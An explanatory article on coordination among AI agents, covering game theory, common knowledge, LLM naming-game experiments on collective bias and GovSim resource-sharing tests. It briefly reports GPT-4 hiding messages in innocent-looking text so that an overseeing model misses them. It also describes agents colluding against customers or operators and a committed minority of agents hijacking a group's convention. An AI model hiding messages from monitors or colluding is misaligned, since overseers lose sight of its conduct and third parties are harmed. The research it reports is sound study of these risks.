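# How AI agents coordinate: shared understanding and unplanned group outcomes

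## Two ways a group of AI agents can come to act together

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps. Most agents today are built around a large language model. Many agents now work side by side. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveys teams in which agents with separate roles plan a task, carry it out and check the result. Agents with different owners also interact in shared settings, as trading programs do on a stock exchange. In both cases, the agents can come to act together in two ways, with good or bad results.

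One way is through shared understanding, where agents act as they do because each has correct expectations about what the others know, intend and will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store. Both love cappuccino and each knows that the other does, so each goes to the coffee bar expecting to find the other there.

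The other way is through an aggregate outcome, a group-level pattern that results from agents' separate choices, though no agent chose or planned it. A dirt path across a lawn is an example. Each walker cuts the corner to save a few seconds, the worn grass makes the shortcut easier for the next walker, and after a month there is a path. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) use the word "emergent" for group behaviour that nobody can deduce from the behaviour of the individual components. They add that good behaviour by every component does not guarantee a good result for the whole.

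The difference affects how to predict and correct a group's behavior. Predicting what the couple will do requires knowing what each believes about the other, and a single loudspeaker announcement is enough to redirect them. Predicting the path requires knowing where people are heading and how fast grass wears. A fence would move the path, but a notice about other walkers' intentions would not. Similarly, if a harmful pattern among AI agents rests on their expectations, an operator can try changing the information they hold about each other. If the pattern is an aggregate outcome, the operator has to change the rules, the payoffs or the mix of agents, and testing the agents one at a time may reveal no fault in any of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about networks of agents, where a system can do its own job properly and still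 contribute to serious harm elsewhere.

The two routes can also combine in a single case. In the eighteenth century, David Hume described how two men rowing a boat fall into a common stroke without any agreement, and how property and money could arise similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes this as a forerunner of Adam Smith's "invisible hand", since order arises from individual decisions with no contract or central authority. Yet in Hume's account, each person keeps to the practice because he expects the others to. A pattern can therefore begin as an unplanned by-product and last because of expectations, so how it started and what sustains it now are separate questions.

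### A stag hunt with numbers

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One of its examples, which goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, shows how expectations affect those choices. Hunters in a forest can join a hunt for a stag, which succeeds only if everyone joins, or hunt hares alone. Suppose there are two agents, and each gets 4 if both hunt the stag. An agent who hunts the stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hares gets 3 whatever the other does. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

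| | Other joins the hunt | Other takes the safe option |
|---|---|---|
| Join the hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Take the safe option | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices where no agent can gain by changing only its own. This game has two in which neither agent randomises. If both hunt, an agent that switched alone would get 3 instead of 4. If both play safe, an agent that switched alone would get 0 instead of 3. Both agents prefer the first equilibrium, but this does not guarantee that they will reach it.

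If an agent assigns probability *p* to the other joining, hunting has an expected payoff of 4*p*, while the safe option has a payoff of 3. Hunting is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is at least 3/4. An agent that is 70% confident that the other will join should choose the safe option, and the other agent will do the same if it reasons the same way and is equally unsure. The threshold depends on the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses 2 for a joint hunt, 0 for a lone hunter and 1 for hares, which lowers the threshold to 1/2.

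In a larger group whose members choose independently, an agent needs much more confidence in each of the others before it joins. Suppose ten agents all have to join, with the original payoffs. If each of the other nine joins with probability *q*, an agent needs *q*⁹ ≥ 3/4, or about 97% confidence in each. If the nine are copies of one model that always choose alike, 75% confidence that they will join is enough. This is an extreme form of correlated behaviour, in which agents choose alike because they share a model, training or context, whether or not they think about each other.

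An agent's reason to hunt depends on what it expects the other agent to do, and the other agent's reason depends on what it expects of the first. So the first agent needs a view about the other's view of it, and so on. One way to end this regress is a focal point, an option that stands out so clearly that each agent expects the other to pick it, like the coffee bar.

Agents can reach the same equilibrium without any such reasoning. In a large population that meets in random pairs, each agent might repeat whichever choice has recently had the higher payoff, with no model of the other agents. If 80% hunt, hunting has an average payoff of 3.2 and spreads, but if 70% hunt, the average is 2.8 and hunting dies out. An observer who later finds everyone hunting cannot tell from that alone which route the group took.

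### Convention and common knowledge

Driving on the right is a different sort of equilibrium from the joint hunt, because driving on the left would serve just as well. The philosopher David Lewis built his book *Convention* (1969) around such cases. On his definition a regularity in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if the following conditions hold, and if it is common knowledge in the population that they do:

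1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects the rest to conform.
3. People have roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.
4. Each prefers that everyone conform, provided that all but one at most are doing so.
5. Some rival regularity, incompatible with this one, would have earned the same preference had people been following it.

The last condition reflects the arbitrariness of conventions. The fourth is stricter than the requirement for a Nash equilibrium, because I must want you to keep to the right as well as wanting to do so myself. The safe option in the stag hunt doesn't meet this fourth condition. An agent that takes it gets 3 whatever the other does, so it has no reason to care what the other chooses. Everyone choosing the safe option is therefore an equilibrium but not a convention.

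*Convention for One* (2026) calls Lewis's account still arguably the received view in philosophy, although nearly every clause has its critics. Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without realising that any alternative exists. Members of an isolated society, for example, might not know that there could be other languages. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore criticised the requirement of common knowledge. Most work on AI agents needs only a looser definition, in which a convention is one of several equally good ways of acting that everyone follows because everyone else does. This definition leaves open how much the members understand about each other. Lewis also thought that conventions tend to become norms, which are rules of conduct that group members expect each other to follow and may enforce. Margaret Gilbert replied that he had shown only a tendency, since rational agents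 could share a convention without ever sanctioning anyone.

Common knowledge means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, gave the idea a precise form for networks of computers. Write *Eφ* for "everyone knows *φ*" and *E*²*φ* for "everyone knows that everyone knows *φ*". Common knowledge, *Cφ*, is then the whole infinite series:

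$$C\varphi \equiv E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

In the basic version of the framework, a processor "knows" a fact if the fact holds in every situation that the processor cannot tell apart from the present one. The term can therefore apply to an AI agent without any claim about its inner life.

The muddy children puzzle shows that higher levels of knowledge, such as knowing that someone else knows a fact, can change what people are able to work out. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which both already know, and then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both answer no the first time. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have answered yes at once. So she must be muddy,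 and she answers yes to the second question, as does Bob. Without the announcement, they would have kept answering no, because each knew that at least one child was muddy but did not know that the other knew it. Halpern and Moses point out that whispering the same sentence to each child in private, unnoticed by the other, would not have helped.

### The coordinated attack problem

Agents on a network may have no one who can address them all at once, so they rely on messages, which can get lost. The coordinated attack problem illustrates the difficulty. Two divisions of an army camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan in advance and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. General A sends the message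 "attack at dawn". A cannot rely on B until B's acknowledgement arrives, and B cannot rely on A until B knows that it arrived. Each acknowledgement therefore needs another, and the exchange never ends, even if every message gets through.

No procedure can guarantee a joint attack if messages can go missing. Suppose one could, and consider the smallest number of delivered messages with which it works. At least one message must arrive, since otherwise B would not know about the attack. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would have attacked even if it had been lost. Because the procedure guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the other general would have attacked too. The procedure would therefore have worked with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that this number was the smallest.

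The generals can be sure of attacking together only if the attack is common knowledge. That requires infinitely many levels of "A knows that B knows", and each delivered message adds at most one. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that where messages can fail to arrive, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have become so with no messages at all. (For example, if everyone can see one clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.) The generals have the same problem if every message is sure to arrive but its timing is uncertain. When a message takes either no time or one second, and nothing in it reveals which, each further level takes another second.

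Computer networks and people coordinate all the time. The impossibility applies only to guaranteed coordination, and most tasks don't need a guarantee. Halpern and Moses describe several weaker states that suitable systems can reach. In one, every member learns a fact within a short window of the others. In another, every member knows it by a stated time on its own clock. Over a channel that loses messages, no procedure can guarantee even that the second general will *eventually* follow the first, but the generals can still coordinate with high probability.

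In the stag hunt, a single unacknowledged message can be enough for two agents to coordinate. Suppose agent A messages B whenever it sights a stag, and then goes hunting. B joins if the message arrives and otherwise takes the safe option. If nine messages in ten get through, A expects 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from hunting, against 3 for staying safe. B can count on 4 when it receives the message. In the one hunt in ten when the message is lost, A hunts alone and gets nothing.

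*Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) argues that the formal models are at fault when they predict that agents will fail to coordinate even where coordinating would be rational. Lederman traces this prediction to hidden assumptions in the models, chiefly that the agents have common knowledge of their own rationality. Whether or not he is right, the fact that agents coordinate doesn't show that they have common knowledge. A claim that they share an understanding requires only that their expectations be good enough for the stakes.

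### Three checks for telling the routes apart

Either route can produce the same pattern, so an observer has to intervene to tell which one did. Three useful interventions are blocking the channel, changing what the agents hear about each other, and adding a few agents that deviate.

A channel is any means by which agents can send each other messages, such as a forum or direct messages. A pattern that survives the first check, and so persists without a channel, may still rest on shared understanding, because agents can have that understanding before they communicate. Drivers, for example, know what a red light means without discussing it at the junction. Halpern and Moses note that machines can likewise have information "inserted into" the processors before they join the system, and their theorem does not apply to common knowledge from that source. Copies of one language model share a great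 deal of such background information, so they may pick the same name, file or moment to act without exchanging messages. Hammond and colleagues observe that either communication or a common cause may explain why two agents' decisions match.

The opposite result can mislead too. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested how many factual questions it could answer from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Cutting the chain of rewrites would have stopped the decline, even though no step depended on expectations about another step. An observer may also think a communication channel is closed when it is open. Hammond and colleagues' report describes work by Motwani and colleagues in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages inside innocent-looking text 26% of the time without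 the overseeing model noticing.

The second, more telling check keeps the task, the payoffs and the channel fixed and changes only what each agent is told about the others, such as that they run on a different model, or that they hunted stag in 60% of past rounds instead of 90%. In the stag hunt, agents that act on expectations should hunt stag when the figure is 90% but not when it is 60%, while agents that merely repeat what worked last time should carry on as before. The check also separates copies that choose alike just because they are alike from copies that reason about their similarity. The latter may cooperate because they expect a partner built the same way to probably choose as they do, which Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. Only their choices should change when they are told that the partner is a different model.

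A refinement based on the muddy children puzzle is to give the agents the same information once in private and once in front of everyone. If only the public version changes their behaviour, they are responding to what the others know. Language models' behaviour can shift with almost any change to a prompt, so a fair test of them also needs a control sentence unrelated to the other agents.

Adding deviant members mostly tests how stable a pattern is. Suppose a share *d* of a randomly paired population always takes the safe option. The others' payoff from hunting is then at most 4(1 − *d*), so the hunt can survive until a quarter of the population has defected. In the ten-agent version, where everyone has to join, one deviant ruins it. Robert Sugden included this kind of resistance in his definition of a convention, which, once established, can withstand a minority that tries to start another.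 But a pattern that no member understands, such as a path worn across a lawn, can be just as hard to disrupt. The *timing* of the response is better evidence of how the agents came to act together. Agents that rely on expectations can change course as soon as they learn that deviants are present, while agents that only follow their own payoffs change after they have lost something. A slow response is weaker evidence, since an agent may also form its expectations from its losses.

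### How groups fail

Either route can lead to failures. Hammond and colleagues sort these failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how closely the agents' goals agree.

Miscoordination is the failure of agents with compatible goals to fit their actions together. Hammond and colleagues produced it with two copies of GPT-3.5 that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one on the American rule of pulling over to the right and the other on what they describe as the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Another model described each road scene to both. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) without this training. The experiment is small and its models are old, but a lack of skill does not explain the result. Each model followed a workable convention, and a test among drivers trained on the same rule would have found nothing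 wrong.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome, among agents whose interests partly clash, that could be better for one agent without being worse for another. They give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This suits the user, but if every assistant did it, nobody could get a table. The stag hunt is a borderline case. Two agents stuck on the safe option would both prefer the joint hunt, so it is natural to call their failure miscoordination. By the strict definitions, however, it is a conflict, because the agents' payoffs differ for some combinations of choices.

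Collusion is cooperation at the expense of others, such as customers, or against what the agents' operators intended. Agents can collude without exchanging messages or making a plan. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high by watching and responding to each other's moves. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They don't expect the same for conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' goals and may get worse as agents become more capable.

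These three categories describe where a group ends up, but a group can also go wrong along the way. One way is instability, where agents that keep adapting to each other never settle or suddenly shift. Q-learning, a simple method of learning from rewards, finds the best policy for a single agent under modest conditions, but several agents using it on each other can go round in cycles. The population of hunters described earlier has a tipping point, where a small change in the share who hunt changes the outcome. When 76% hunt, the payoff from hunting is 3.04 and hunting spreads, but at 74% the payoff is 2.96 and hunting collapses.

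Another way is a cascade, in which each agent's error or action triggers or justifies the next one's. Qi and colleagues describe how an invented fact or a misdirected message can spread through successive rounds of a team's work until the original mistake is hard to find. Tracing it by hand becomes slow as the records grow longer. Searching for it also makes sense only if some agent made a decisive mistake, and in an aggregate outcome every agent may have done its own job correctly.

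## Agents that settle on a common name in pairs

The naming game is a model of how a group can come to call a thing by one name when nobody picks the name for everyone. Luc Steels studied an early version in 1995, and Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues published the standard minimal form in 2006. Each simulated agent keeps a list of words, which starts empty, and the program repeats four steps:

1. It draws two agents at random and makes one the speaker and the other the hearer.
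2. The speaker utters a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the hearer already has that word, both agents delete every other word.
4. If the hearer lacks it, the hearer adds it to its list.

The number of words grows at first. Then some words spread and displace others until only one remains. These agents follow a fixed rule, so the group agrees without any agent expecting anything of another.

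Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language models play a version of the game. In their main set-up, 24 copies of one model choose from ten letters. The program draws two agents at random, and both pick a letter at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they differ. An agent sees both players' choices and the points from its own last five rounds, but nothing about the rest of the group. The program shuffles the list of letters for every agent at every turn, so agents can't match simply by taking the first one. The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

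Each agent reads in its prompt that "Player 1" is playing 100 rounds with "Player 2", that each player wants as many points as possible, and that the agent must choose for Player 1. The partner actually keeps changing, but the prompt doesn't mention a group. No payoff depends on whether the whole group agrees.

Groups of agents from each of the four models nevertheless settled on a single name, and all but those using Llama 2, the oldest model, did so by about the fifteenth round. If a round means as many pairings as there are agents, as in the team's later work, fifteen rounds is 360 pairings, or about 30 per agent. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed, in a similar number of rounds, and so did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

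### A run with four agents

The example run below uses only two names, Q and M, to make the process easier to follow. Its percentages come from Ashery and colleagues, who measured how often a Llama 3.1 agent picks each name after the histories it is most likely to have in its first three rounds. The pairings and first choices are invented.

| Pairing | Choices | Reason for the choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
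| 1 | Agent 1: Q. Agent 2: M | With no memory, each choice is close to a coin toss | Miss |
| 2 | Agent 3: M. Agent 4: M | The same | Match |
| 3 | Agent 1: M. Agent 3: M | Agent 1 missed against M and switches to it (95.1%). Agent 3 repeats its success (99.0%) | Match |
| 4 | Agent 2: Q. Agent 4: M | Agent 2 missed against Q and switches to it (99.5%). Agent 4 repeats its success (99.0%) | Miss |
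| 5 | Agent 1: M. Agent 2: M | Agent 1 repeats its success (100.0%). Agent 2 has now missed with both names and picks M (84.8%) | Match |
| 6 | Agent 3: M. Agent 4: Q | Agent 3 repeats its success (99.9%). Agent 4 missed against Q and switches to it (84.1%) | Miss |

Agent 4 chose Q while its partner chose M, so the two failed to match. The measurements stop at the third choice, but if agent 4 again copies its partner's name, all four agents will be using M. Every later pairing will then be a match, and each match will add more Ms to the agents' memories.

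Two habits produce this result. After a match, an agent keeps its name (99.4% of the time on the second choice), and after a mismatch it switches to its partner's name (97.3%). For example, agent 1 takes M from agent 2, keeps it after matching agent 3, and uses it again when it next meets agent 2, which has since tried Q. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) calls this mutual in-context learning. One agent's arbitrary choice enters another agent's memory and becomes evidence for that agent's next choice.

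### A bias that single agents do not show

Swapping Q and M in the same run changes the probabilities of the agents' choices. By the fifth pairing of the swapped run, agent 2 has failed to match with both names, in the opposite order from before. It then picks Q 45.1% of the time, whereas it picked M 84.8% of the time in the original run. In the sixth pairing, agent 4 abandons Q 93.6% of the time, compared with 84.1% for M. The group is therefore more likely to lose an early agreement on Q than one on M.

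Testing agents individually would not reveal this. In 10,000 trials with an empty memory, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time, which is within the range of chance. Averaged over the likely histories, it picked M 48.7% of the time on the second choice and 56.3% on the third. Once M is slightly ahead, agents encounter it more often and have more successes with it, so the lead grows. Ashery and colleagues call the result a collective bias.

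All 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M, as did all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents, although individual Llama 3 agents had picked M slightly less than half the time (2,435 of 5,000 trials). M also won in 36 of 40 Llama 2 groups and 26 of 40 Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as Claude's about 8% of the time, so the evidence that Claude groups favor M is weak. The choice of letters also matters. Llama 3 groups always preferred X to Y, but they chose F over J in only 24 of 40 runs, which could easily be chance.

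Sometimes a group's choice does reflect what its members prefer alone. When the whole alphabet was available, Llama 3 groups always settled on A, the letter that single agents overwhelmingly picked at the start. This is partly correlated behaviour, since copies of one model begin with the same favourite. A shared favourite can't explain the M groups, though, because their members began with no measurable favourite. The bias also doesn't come only from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Ashery and colleagues repeated the measurement on Llama 3.1 without that training, using two random strings as names, and one string's share of choices rose from 50.6% on the first choice to 63.0% on the second.

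### Larger groups and mixed groups

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025), by largely the same team, examines how the bias changes with the number of agents. Running thousands of language models at once is expensive, but with two names and a memory of five rounds, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The team therefore extracted a model's probability of choosing each name for every possible memory, and simulated agents drew their choices from this table. In smaller groups, the simulations closely matched runs with the models themselves.

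The team tested four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B) on eleven pairs of socially loaded words. In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. A single Llama 3.1 agent, for example, prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay". Groups of different models can also settle on different words even when their single agents behave almost identically. For the pair "her" and "his", QwQ and Phi-4 groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". The minimal naming game, in which an agent's bias stays fixed regardless of its memory, can only strengthen an existing preference.

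The bias also grows with the group. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose as follows:

| Agents | Groups settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Group size has this effect for the same reason that a biased coin is more predictable over many tosses. A coin that lands heads 56% of the time gives a majority of heads about 59% of the time in three tosses, but almost always in 1,000. In a small group, one or two lucky matches can fill most of the memories with the less favoured word. In a large group, the luck averages out, and a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories decides the outcome. Tanaka describes the same shift, from a lottery to the selection of weak biases.

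For a very large group, Flint and colleagues drop chance altogether and follow the share of agents in each memory state. Let $s_m$ be the share whose memory is *m*, and let $T(a,b \to m)$ be the probability that an agent with memory *a* ends up with memory *m* after meeting an agent with memory *b*. Then

$$\frac{ds_m}{dt} = \sum_{a,b} s_a\, s_b\, T(a,b \to m) \; - \; s_m.$$

The sum adds the agents whose latest meeting leaves them with memory *m*, and the last term removes agents as new rounds replace their memories. Full agreement on either word usually makes the right-hand side zero, so the group can remain there, but it stays there after a small disturbance only if that state is stable. For most models and word pairs, either only one of the two agreements is stable, or both are stable but a group that starts with empty memories always ends at the same one. Large Llama groups choosing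 between "less" and "more" are an exception, because neither agreement is stable and the group stays mixed.

The group size at which the outcome becomes certain ranges from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tested three GPT-4o agents on the word pair above would see each word win about half the time, and could not tell from this that a thousand of them always choose the same word.

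A result this certain may no longer be arbitrary, as a convention should be. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) counts a shared behaviour as a norm only if similar groups in similar conditions can settle on different versions of it. The original experiment meets that test, though only weakly because of the bias, and the same game in a large enough group doesn't. Lewis's definition is more lenient. It requires only that the rival name would have worked if everyone had been using it, which is true wherever agreement on either name is stable.

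Each of these groups consisted of copies of one model, but many real systems mix strong models with cheaper ones. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) put eight agents from each of three related models into a group and filled each agent's memory with its own model's label, a meaningless five-letter string. In all seven model families tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 5, the group most often adopted the strongest model's label. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the group adopted the largest model's label in 78% of trials. When the three models were similar in size but came from different families, the group adopted their labels in 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, close to an even split.

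The strongest model's label won, although no label was better than another. Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to how strongly the model favors the most common label in its own memory. If 60% of an agent's memory is one label, a weak model might use that label about 60% of the time and a strong one much more often. Agents running the strong model therefore keep repeating their own label for longer, while the others switch between labels.

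### Overturning an established name

Ashery and colleagues also tested how well an established name survives. They started with groups of agents whose memories contained only one name, either M or Q, and added committed agents that always used the other name. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that converted the whole group.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
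|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Overturning a name takes more committed agents when groups are collectively biased towards it. In all three Llama models, M, the name that new groups favour, is harder to overturn than Q. In Claude, whose groups had only a slight preference, five committed agents are enough to overturn either name. Llama 3.1 groups drop Q without any committed agents, because their members occasionally try M and then stay with it.

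Comparisons between the models are less reliable. The Llama 3 agents remembered three rounds instead of five, and their figures come from three runs per condition instead of ten. For the other models, a minority counted as successful only if it converted the group within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

If every agent knew which names the others were using and chose the one with the higher expected score, a minority should not be able to win. Suppose a share *d* of an agent's possible partners use the new name. Keeping the old one then earns 100(1 − *d*) − 50*d* points on average, and switching earns 100*d* − 50(1 − *d*), so switching is better only when *d* is above one half. But the agents in the experiment see at most five rounds, and one or two misses can be enough to make them switch, which then causes misses for others. People behave similarly.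 In an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues (2018), a committed minority of about a quarter could overturn a group's convention.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran an independent version of the experiment with twelve smaller open models. The study could estimate a tipping point for seven of them. A minority of 20% was enough to overturn the name in two, and the other five needed 30% or more. In two further models, no minority of up to 40% overturned the name. The threshold therefore varies between language models, and the human figure is a poor guide to any one of them.

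Full agreement is therefore a poor indicator of how stable a convention is. A single stubborn agent can convert a Llama 3 group that agrees on Q, while a group that agrees on M withstands up to five. This is a security problem, since anyone who controls a few agents might be able to change what the whole group does. Stability can also be a problem, because an operator might have to take over two thirds of a group like the Llama 2 one to replace a harmful convention.

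### Whether the models already knew the game

Language models learn from text that probably includes the research on coordination games. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the agents may be reproducing text from their training data. They gave 14 models the rules from the original prompt and asked each one ten times whether it recognised the set-up, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many also predicted that everyone would converge, but less reliably.

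Barrie and Törnberg also object that the experiment's code cuts an agent's word list to the last matching name, as in the third step of the minimal game. They argue that this would make agreement trivial. The original researchers defend it as a standard part of the naming game. Later simulations by Flint and colleagues answer the objection better, because both words remain available after every match and the groups still agree.

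Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who wrote the original study, answered the main charge in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They asked eight models, five times each, whether the prompt described a single opponent or a whole population, and the answer was always a single opponent. So when the models predicted convergence, they were mostly describing two players who find a name and stick to it. In a population, this strategy would prevent agreement, because different pairs would settle on different names. They add that agents reproducing a known outcome would not give up an established name under pressure from a minority, and that a known outcome does not explain why Llama 3.1 groups abandon the name Q unprompted.

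Each side is right about a different part of the process. Barrie and Törnberg show that models can identify the type of game and give a sensible rule for it. Models may well have learned in training to keep their choice after a match and copy their partner's after a miss, and the reply doesn't rule this out. But a model can't look up which letter will win, or that a group of six will reverse a preference each member has alone, because those results depend on who meets whom and on how each model responds to particular histories.

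Recognising a game is also weak evidence that a model relies on that knowledge. Bin Tareaf asked models whether they recognised the experiments they were taking part in, and their answers did not predict how they played. Another result supports the critics' view. Bin Tareaf reports that agents still formed conventions when the payoffs were changed to reward *different* names. An agent that keeps matching when it loses points by doing so seems to be following a habit or a script, at least in these small models.

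Barrie and Törnberg would be convinced by a game that no model could have met in training. The experiment by Minegishi and colleagues partly meets this standard, since its prompt mentions no payoffs and no goal of agreement, and the groups still settle on one label. But the prompt describes players who repeatedly choose a label for the same thing, so a model could still recognise the game. Anagnou and Salge raise a separate limitation of the original experiment. Its designers rewarded the agents for matching, and researchers already knew that such payoffs produce conventions, so the experiment cannot show which conventions agents would form for reasons of their own.

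### Expectations or feedback from memory

Copies of a model that share a favourite name, or a habit of taking the first item in a list, can agree before they have learned anything about each other. This explains some of the agreement in these experiments. When Bin Tareaf gave every agent the same ten names in the same order, six models agreed as early as the study could detect. In the five whose records were complete, the first twenty pairings all matched on the first name in the list. When each agent got a separately shuffled list, those five models still converged on a single name each, but needed 75 to 129 pairings to do so.

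The groups that Ashery and colleagues studied had to learn a common name, because their lists were shuffled and several of the models had no measurable favourite. Their learning fell well short of shared understanding. Each prompt falsely described one lasting partner, and the agents' behaviour would have been a poor response even to such a partner. If two Llama 3.1 agents played only each other and chose different names in the first round, the measured percentages imply that both would switch to the other's name, and so mismatch again, about 95% of the time. An agent that considered what a partner like itself would do next would anticipate this. The agents instead behaved as if their partner would repeat its last choice, which worked better in a group with changing partners than it would have for a fixed pair.

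The answer format left little room for elaborate reasoning, because an agent had to give its letter before it could write out a reason. Simulations by Flint and colleagues show that a table linking each memory to a probability is enough to reproduce the group's behaviour. The models may still form expectations, whose effects the table would include.

In an earlier naming game with people, several participants guessed partway through that their partner had changed. Researchers could tell language models that their partner has changed, or that most of the group now uses Q, without altering the models' memories. This would show whether expectations matter more than the present evidence supports.

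For now, feedback from memory best explains how the common name arises. Expectations may help to maintain it, but only in a weak sense of the word. An agent with five matches on M in its memory picks M. If that counts as expecting M from the next partner, the expectation is correct, even though the agent doesn't know that there is a group.

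## Agents that share a fishery

In the naming game, an agent loses nothing by following the group, but when agents share a fishery, each can gain by taking more than its share while everyone bears the loss. Economists call this a common-pool problem, because anyone in the group can take from the stock and whatever one member takes is gone for the rest. AI agents also have common pools, such as a queue that too many join at once. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), the agents of different users shared computing budgets and calendars.

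The best-known test of the problem with language models is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its main version, five copies of one model play fishermen who share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has three steps:

1. Each agent privately chooses how many tons to catch. If the five want more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish at random, ton by ton.
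2. A mayor announces what everyone caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat.
3. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake collapses for good.

A run lasts at most 12 months. According to the prompt, each ton earns $1,000 and each fisherman wants the best income "in the long run over many months". The prompt contains no instruction to protect the lake.

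### The arithmetic of overfishing

If the stock is *h* and the group catches *x* in total, next month's stock is 2(*h* − *x*), up to the limit of 100. The stock therefore holds steady or grows as long as the group takes no more than half of it. From a full lake that is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. Two extra tons per agent are enough to empty the lake in the third month:

| Month | Stock at the start | Total catch | Left | After doubling |
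|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 (the agents want 60) | 0 | 0 |

Each agent ends up with 32 tons on average, compared with the 120 it would have caught by taking 10 a month for a year. The group could still have saved the lake in the second month if all five had cut their catch to 6 tons each, because the remaining 50 tons would have doubled to 100.

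Now suppose only one agent, Luke, overfishes. He takes 20 tons in the first month while the others take 10 each, so the lake again falls to 80. If all five then cut to 6 tons to refill it, Luke has 26 tons after two months instead of 20, and each of the others has 16. The group has lost 10 tons, but Luke has gained 6. To remove his gain, the others would have to get him to catch nothing in the second month while they took 7.5 tons each.

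Luke also has little reason to hold back unless he expects the other four to do the same. If they each take 25 tons, the lake will be empty whatever he does. Expectations matter, as they do in the stag hunt, but in the fishery an agent can profit by breaking an agreement that everyone else keeps.

### Which groups kept the lake alive in 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o kept the fishery going for 12 months in every run. Claude 3 Opus did so in three runs, Alibaba's Qwen-110B in two and GPT-4 in one. The other models failed every time, mostly in the first month. The agents fish before they first talk, so the groups that failed in the first month emptied the lake before any discussion.

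Survival is a rough measure of success. GPT-4-turbo agents caught about 109 tons each over the year, but GPT-4o agents caught only 71, when they could have caught 120 without harming the fishery.

Success at the lake also didn't carry over to other settings. GovSim has two other scenarios with the same growth rule, in which shepherds share a pasture and factory owners pollute a river. GPT-4-turbo never ruined the lake, but it ruined the pasture in all five runs and the river in four. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect in their *Reproducibility Study* of GovSim. They replaced the lake with a shared house where someone has to take out the rubbish as it piles up, and kept the mathematics the same. Several models that emptied the lake within two months, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini, kept the house livable for the full year. The agents sometimes proposed taking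 turns, which they never did at the lake. The models may have done better in the house because their training data contained more about sharing chores than about sharing fish.

In the lake scenario, Curvo and colleagues re-ran models three times each and got the same passes and failures as the original study. They also found that DeepSeek-V3 passes. GPT-4o-mini failed because its agents divided the entire lake equally in the first month, taking 20 tons each.

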